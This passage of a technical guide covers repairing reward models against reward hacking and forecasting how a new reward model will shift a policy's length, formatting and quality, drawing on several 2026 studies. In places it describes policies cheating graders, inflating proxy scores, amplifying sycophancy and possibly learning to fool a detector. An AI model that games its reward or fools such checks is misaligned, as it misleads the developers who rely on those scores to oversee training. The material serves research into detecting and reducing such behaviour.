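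Developers already use similar corrections. According to the report on Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grader sets the reward for confirmed cheating to zero, and the share of such cases stayed below 2 per cent throughout training. In a small experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that audits increased correct answers and reduced cheating even when they covered only a quarter of responses. All of these methods depend on the stronger judge, because an audit confirms the inflated score if the judge shares the proxy's error.

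### Costs and use with DPO

A reward model affects DPO only through the preference pairs it labels, so a change to the reward model must alter which response wins, how certain the label is, or which pairs are kept. With the three models that score C at 2, 2 and −1, C still beats B by majority vote, but B wins if the minimum score is used. Averaging the models' predictions gives C a 53 per cent chance of winning, which a method that accepts soft labels, such as DP3O, could use.

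It is better to send the pairs on which the three models disagree to a stronger judge than to drop them. Dropping them would remove every pair that contains C, leaving only A–B pairs, and the DPO loss then doesn't determine C's probability.

Occasional audits are less effective in DPO because a label can't impose a large penalty. Suppose the reward model always prefers C to B and a judge corrects 20 per cent of the labels. C still wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the loss is lowest when C's implicit reward is 1.39 higher than B's. To reverse the preference, the developer would have to correct more than half of the labels or give each corrected pair more than four times the normal weight.

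Bounded shaping does not change ordinary DPO labels, because it preserves the order of the scores. *PROBE* (2026), a study of agents that check whether other agents follow company policies, likewise found that DPO was stable but less responsive to refinements in reward size. DRRO and SignCert-PO need online scoring because they depend on the current policy's samples.

| Repair | Error it addresses | Main extra cost | Use with DPO |
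|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Errors that the members don't share | Several reward models to train and run | Relabelling or soft labels |
| Weight averaging | The same, with less protection | Several to train, one to run | Relabelling |
| DRRO | Errors in the size of the scores | Calibration with a better judge | None directly |
| Bounded shaping | Extreme scores | Almost none | No effect on ordinary labels |
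| SignCert-PO | Updates that a small change in the reward model would reverse | Almost none, apart from tuning | None directly |
| Debiasing | Biases the developer has identified | New pairs and retraining | Corrected pairs |
| Fresh labels | Errors on the policy's current responses | Labels and repeated training | New pairs in each round |
| SAVE | Unclear distinctions between current responses | Reward-model training alongside the policy | Relabelling |
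| Audits | Errors that a stronger judge can recognise | The judge's time | Relabelling, with extra weight on corrections |

For online training with a learned reward, SignCert-PO is a reasonable first step because it adds little computation and needs no new reward model. If the policy still exploits a particular feature, the developer needs corrected data or a stronger judge, since reducing the weight of doubtful scores can't reveal errors in scores that the reward model gives with high confidence. Before starting another full run, the developer can score a few thousand existing samples with the repaired reward model to see which behaviours it now rewards, as in Wang and colleagues' forecasting method.

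## Predicting the effect of a new reward model before training

Developers usually find out how a repaired reward model affects a policy by training one on it. In their forecasting study, Wang and colleagues estimate this effect before training, in three steps.

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the old and the new reward model, and subtract to get the change in score, Δr.
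3. Choose a feature, such as length or the number of headings. Compute its covariance with Δr among the responses to each prompt, then average over prompts.

A negative covariance means that training on the new reward model should produce less of the feature than training on the old one. The study's main set of training runs took about 770 GPU-hours, while all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training took under 100.

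The covariance must be computed within each prompt because an offset shared by all the answers to a prompt does not affect training. Suppose the new reward model scores every answer to a coding question 2 points higher, and coding answers are long. A covariance pooled over all prompts would wrongly predict that training makes answers longer.

### Why a feature follows the covariance

Suppose one small training step multiplies each response's probability by exp(η r(y)) and rescales, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the new probability is

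π(y) × [ 1 + η ( r(y) − r̄ ) ],

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Multiplying by the feature f(y) and adding up over responses shows that the feature's average changes by

η Σ π(y) f(y) ( r(y) − r̄ ) = η Cov(f, r).

The same step with the new reward model changes the average of f by η Cov(f, r_new), so the two changes differ by η Cov(f, Δr). After k steps, the difference is about kη Cov(f, Δr), provided the policy has not moved far. The KL coefficient β does not appear in this formula. Evolutionary biologists use the same formula, part of the Price equation, to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait.

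The closed-form optimum leads to the same covariance. Changing the reward by Δr multiplies the old optimal policy by exp(Δr/β) and rescales it. This has the form of the small step above, with Δr in place of r and 1/β in place of η, so the feature changes by about Cov(f, Δr)/β. Both results fit one formula,

change in f ≈ κ Cov(f, Δr),

where κ is kη early in training and 1/β at the optimum.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, independently derived an exact version for the move from the reference policy to the optimum. Applied to a change in score, it is

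Cov( f, exp(Δr/β) ) / average of exp(Δr/β).

### The three-response example

Give A, B and C lengths of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and let the new reward model lower C's score by 1. Under the reference policy, the average length is 170 and the average of Δr is −0.1. The covariance is

0.1 × 400 × (−1) − 170 × (−0.1) = −23,

so length should fall. The table compares this forecast at β = 1 with the exact change for two other cases as well.

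| Policy to which the score change is applied | Cut in C's score | Average length before | Forecast change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1 | 170 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reference policy | 1 | 170 | −23 | −15.5 |
| Optimal policy for the old scores | 1 | 242 | −50.2 | −39.7 |

The forecast is accurate for a small edit but overshoots for a large one. It treats exp(−1) as 0 instead of 0.37, so it in effect predicts that C's probability will fall from 0.1 to 0.01, when it actually falls to 0.04. The last row shows why the samples should come from the current policy. That policy produces C three times as often as the reference policy, so the same edit has a much larger effect.

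The forecast is relative to continued training on the old reward model. If a policy were trained from the reference policy on the new scores of 0, 1 and 1, its responses would still get longer, from 170 tokens to 202, but training on the old scores would have increased their length to 242.

Sixteen samples of one prompt are too few to estimate the covariance reliably. In the example, the covariance is −23, and its standard error would be about 15. Averaging over 200 similar prompts would reduce the standard error to about 1.

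The exact formula also gives the size of edit needed to stop a behaviour from spreading. Shapira and colleagues wanted to keep a policy from agreeing with users' false beliefs more often after training than before. They prove that the smallest sufficient correction subtracts

β log( m₁ / m₀ )

from the score of every agreeing response, if this number is positive. Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses and m₀ the average among the rest, both under the reference policy. If C were the only agreeing response, m₁ would be 7.39 and m₀ 1.76, and the correction would be 1.43. The optimal policy would then give C exactly its original 10 per cent, and the expected gold reward would be 0.617 instead of 0.467. The researchers did not train a policy with this correction. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool.

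### Covariance against prices

A more obvious method is to measure how much a feature raises the score from each reward model. A developer can delete all the headings from a response, leave everything else unchanged and measure how far the score drops. Wang and colleagues call the average drop the feature's "price". Multiplying the changes in price between the reward models by the covariances among the features gives an alternative forecast.

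The feature-based and covariance forecasts agree only if the listed features account for the whole change in score. Suppose C is the only response with a bulleted list. The new model gives 0.5 less reward for the list and lowers C's score by another 0.5 for something the developer has not listed. The feature-based forecast of the change in length is then −11.5, half the covariance forecast, because it omits the second deduction.

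The separate effects of two features on reward also don't sum to their combined effect when the effect of one depends on the other. In the study, deleting headings and bold text lowered a response's reward by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting both lowered it by 0.485.

### Tests on designed and real edits

To test the forecasts on reward models that differed in known ways, Wang and colleagues retrained copies of one reward model on 5,997 preference pairs. In about 2,400 of these pairs, one response was a copy of the other with a feature deleted. By changing only the labels on these pairs, they raised or lowered the reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They made eight models this way, plus a control trained on labels that reproduced the original model's preferences.

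The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with RLOO at β = 0.005 in the set-up Wang and colleagues had used to study rent-seeking. Six partly trained policies were each trained for 200 more steps with each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. All forecasts were fixed before the first run.

The researchers left out two of the eight edits, under a rule set in advance, because responses grew until 48 and 30 per cent of them reached the length limit. That left 24 forecasts of direction, one for each of four features under each of six edits. Twenty had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 were correct. The table also gives the share of the change in headings, list markers and length that each method explained by the end of the runs.

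| Test | Consistent forecasts with the right direction | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed edits, RLOO | 20 of 20 | 82% | 50% |
| Designed edits, RLOO, reward spreads equalised | – | 66% | 59% |
| Designed edits, GRPO | 22 of 22 | 75% | 55% |
| Real upgrades, coefficients from the first test | 7 of 7 | 66% | – |
| Real upgrades, coefficients refitted | – | 77% | 30% |

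The perfect score on direction does not distinguish the methods, because the price method also got all 20 directions right in the first test. The price method explained only 7 per cent of the change in length, against 84 per cent for the covariance method, but it did better on headings, with 87 per cent against 71. Leaving out the two runaway edits did not inflate the covariance method's result. With all eight edits included, the covariance method explained 83 per cent and the price method 15 per cent.

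The figure of 82 per cent is partly a fit, because the researchers estimated κ for each feature from the same runs. The real upgrades were a stricter test, because the researchers kept those values of κ when they replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 pairs, with one of three models trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The forecast still explained 66 per cent, or 74 per cent after they extended the test from three starting policies to six. It was least accurate for a Llama reward model, under which the policy added about three times as many headings as predicted.

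The method needs a small change for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. The developer divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt before taking the covariance. In the example, the covariance of length with the score falls from 58 to 35 under RLOO, a drop of 40 per cent. After the division it falls from 87 to 70, a drop of 20 per cent, because lowering C's score also reduces the spread. In the experiments, the adjustment made little difference. The adjusted covariance explained 90 per cent of the early change, against 86 per cent for the raw covariance, and the two explained the same share at step 200.

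### How long the forecast of quality lasts

The feature f can also be a measure of quality, such as the score from a stronger judge. Wang and colleagues used the gold reward, and also rent, the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six designed edits by their effect on rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, and the edits that had looked best were mostly the worst. The same reversal occurred with GRPO, and again when the researchers gave every reward model the same initial spread of scores. A short pilot would have misled a developer just as badly, because the observed ranking at step 25 had reversed by step 200.

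The three real upgrades stayed in the same order. Each was forecast from three starting policies, and all nine forecasts correctly predicted that rent would fall and gold reward would rise.

Wang and colleagues link the reversal to how far the policy moves. In the designed edits, late rent was highest where the policy had built up the most extra KL divergence, and the largest divergences followed cuts in the reward for headings. None of the real upgrades made such a cut. They found this pattern only after seeing the results, so they ran a new test with a cut and an increase of equal size. The policy moved further after the cut in all nine comparisons, but larger moves did not consistently bring larger drops in gold reward, so the test only partly confirmed the explanation.

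The size of the predicted effects may matter too. The designed edits were meant to change formatting, and their predicted effects on rent were all within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, compared with −0.03 to −0.07 for the upgrades. Effects this close together are easy to rank wrongly. By step 200, rent had risen by up to 0.23 under the designed edits.

A forecast of rent can be a poor guide to quality. For 13 repairs from the rent-seeking study, including audits and length penalties, the covariance ranked the changes in rent with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99, but the changes in gold reward with a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.51. The researchers already knew these outcomes when they designed the calculation.

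### How the response depends on β

The two derivations give different values of κ, and a simple model connects them. Suppose training changes only how strongly the policy favours one feature, and the KL penalty pulls back in proportion to the distance moved. After t steps, the feature has changed by

( Cov(f, Δr) / β ) × ( 1 − exp(−ηβt) ).

For small t this is about ηt Cov(f, Δr), which doesn't depend on β. For large t it levels off at Cov(f, Δr)/β.

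Wang and colleagues tested this in 18 runs of 400 steps, comparing the control with a reward model that gave higher rewards for headings and list markers. The last two columns below show predictions scaled up from the result at β = 0.01. The first is based on the assumption that the eventual change is proportional to 1/β, and the second on the assumption that it is proportional to 1/(β + 0.0065).

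| β | Initial rise, elements per step | Time constant, steps | Eventual rise, elements per response | Expected from 1/β | Expected from 1/(β + 0.0065) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.150 | 42 | 7.4 | 15.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.122 | 28 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The initial rise hardly varied with β, as predicted. The eventual rise was larger at small β, but by much less than the theory implies. The policy behaved as if something besides the KL penalty was also restraining it, with a strength of about 0.0065, which is more than the penalty itself at β = 0.005. The researchers suggest finite step sizes or clipped updates as possible causes, but did not test either.

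The extra pull varies, so other developers cannot assume it will have the same value in their own training. In the later test with equal and opposite changes in reward, it was 0.0029 after the increase and absent after the decrease. The value of 1/β is a poor guide to the size of an effect. In the main experiment, 1/β was 200, but the fitted values of κ after 200 steps were between 41 and 49.

### Evidence from other groups

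The experiments above come from one group and one small policy. Shapira and colleagues offer an independent check on the direction of the forecast, though for best-of-n rather than reinforcement learning. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

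The evidence on predicting entropy is less favourable. One theory relates the change in entropy at each training step to a covariance between tokens' log probabilities and their advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two in real runs, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used. However, changes between consecutive steps are very noisy. Wang and colleagues removed much of this noise by averaging over many steps and comparing the averages with a control run that used the same random seed and prompts.

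Rare behaviour is a more serious limit, because a covariance can only reflect responses that appear in the sample. With 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would probably not appear at all. A training run of 200 steps with 512 responses each would produce it about ten times, and a high score could then make it common. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tiny models trained on puzzles. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, and about 35 such groups gave a 50% chance. This threshold is not a general rule, because it changed with the learning rate and model size.

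Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical way to handle this. The starting policy rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so the team first trained it on examples of doing so. They then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and dropped the questions on which every response earned the same reward. The team also found that a policy's starting score can be a poor guide to how fast it will improve. When they rewrote the reasoning in the initial training examples, the starting score didn't change, but it then rose much faster under the same reinforcement-learning recipe.

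*SimHack* (2026) argues that the onset of reward hacking can't be predicted from the initial policy alone, because it also depends on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of samples. This is consistent with the reversal in Wang and colleagues' late rankings, since their forecast uses only the initial policy. *SimHack* bases its forecasts on reference runs, which typically need less compute than the run being forecast.

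If policies trained on other rewards already exist, a developer can combine them to preview the new policy. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the fact that adding rewards multiplies the corresponding changes in probability. In the example, the new scores of 0, 1 and 1 are the old scores plus a reward of −1 for C. Multiplying the changes made by the optimal policies for those two rewards gives exactly the new optimum, 0.269, 0.585 and 0.146. If a reward is not an exact sum of earlier ones, the method fits the best weights on a small scored sample, then checks how well the combination explains the new scores on held-out responses. Of the 23 predictions that passed this check, 3 failed badly, compared with 15 of the 27 that did not pass. Unlike the covariance, the method produces text that a developer can read. However, the tests mainly used a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and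 do not cover rare failures.

### Why the forecast does not carry over to offline DPO

The covariance forecast assumes that every change in score affects the policy, but an ordinary DPO label changes only when two scores swap order. If the new model lowers C's score by 0.5, the forecast is a drop of 11.5 tokens, but C still outscores B and no label changes. If it lowers C's score by 1.5, the label flips on every comparison of B with C.

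The forecast also averages over the policy's own responses rather than those in the dataset. The second derivation still holds under the ideal conditions in which DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same optimum, but real datasets are far from meeting those conditions. Hamidieh and colleagues tested their method on policies trained with offline DPO. The combined policy matched the reward of the directly trained policy, but it was closer to that policy than the reference model was on only 13 of 32 rewards, compared with all 32 when they used GRPO.

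A developer who uses DPO can instead relabel the existing pairs with the new reward model, count the labels that change, and compare the average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses before and after relabelling. The comparison shows whether the new labels favour longer or shorter responses, but it doesn't predict what the trained policy will write. The covariance forecast should work better for online DPO with soft labels, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on RLOO and GRPO.

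### A checklist for online training

Before the run:

1. Sample from the current policy with exactly the settings that training will use. Wang and colleagues had to discard their first measurements because they had left out the chat template, which inflated the prices by a factor of about 3.
2. Put both reward models on the scale that training will use. For GRPO, divide by the standard deviation within each prompt.
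3. Compute the covariance for length, formatting, refusals and any other behaviour that matters, and for the score of a stronger judge. Resample the prompts to get an interval for each, and ignore any sign whose interval includes zero.
4. Estimate sizes from a past edit in the same pipeline, after the same number of steps. Do not use 1/β.
5. List the behaviours that hardly appear in the sample. The forecast does not cover them, so they need a pilot run or separate tests.
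6. Note any common feature that the new model pays less for, since the forecast failed most often after such cuts.

During the run:

1. Compare the policy with a control trained on the old reward model, because the forecast is a difference between the two.
2. Check the predicted directions after about 30 steps, but don't choose between similar edits that early.
3. Track the KL divergence from the starting policy and the share of responses at the length limit. Wang and colleagues stopped treating a run as a test of the forecast once that share passed 10 per cent.
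4. Repeat the sampling and scoring at a checkpoint. In one set of runs after a price cut, the covariance had doubled by step 400, and in another it had changed sign. If it has moved that much, replace the original forecast with the new one.
5. Have people label fresh responses as the policy improves. Reflection AI did this every two weeks and found that coverage mattered most to raters for early checkpoints, while focus mattered more for later ones. A judge calibrated on the early labels would have forecast the wrong kind of improvement.
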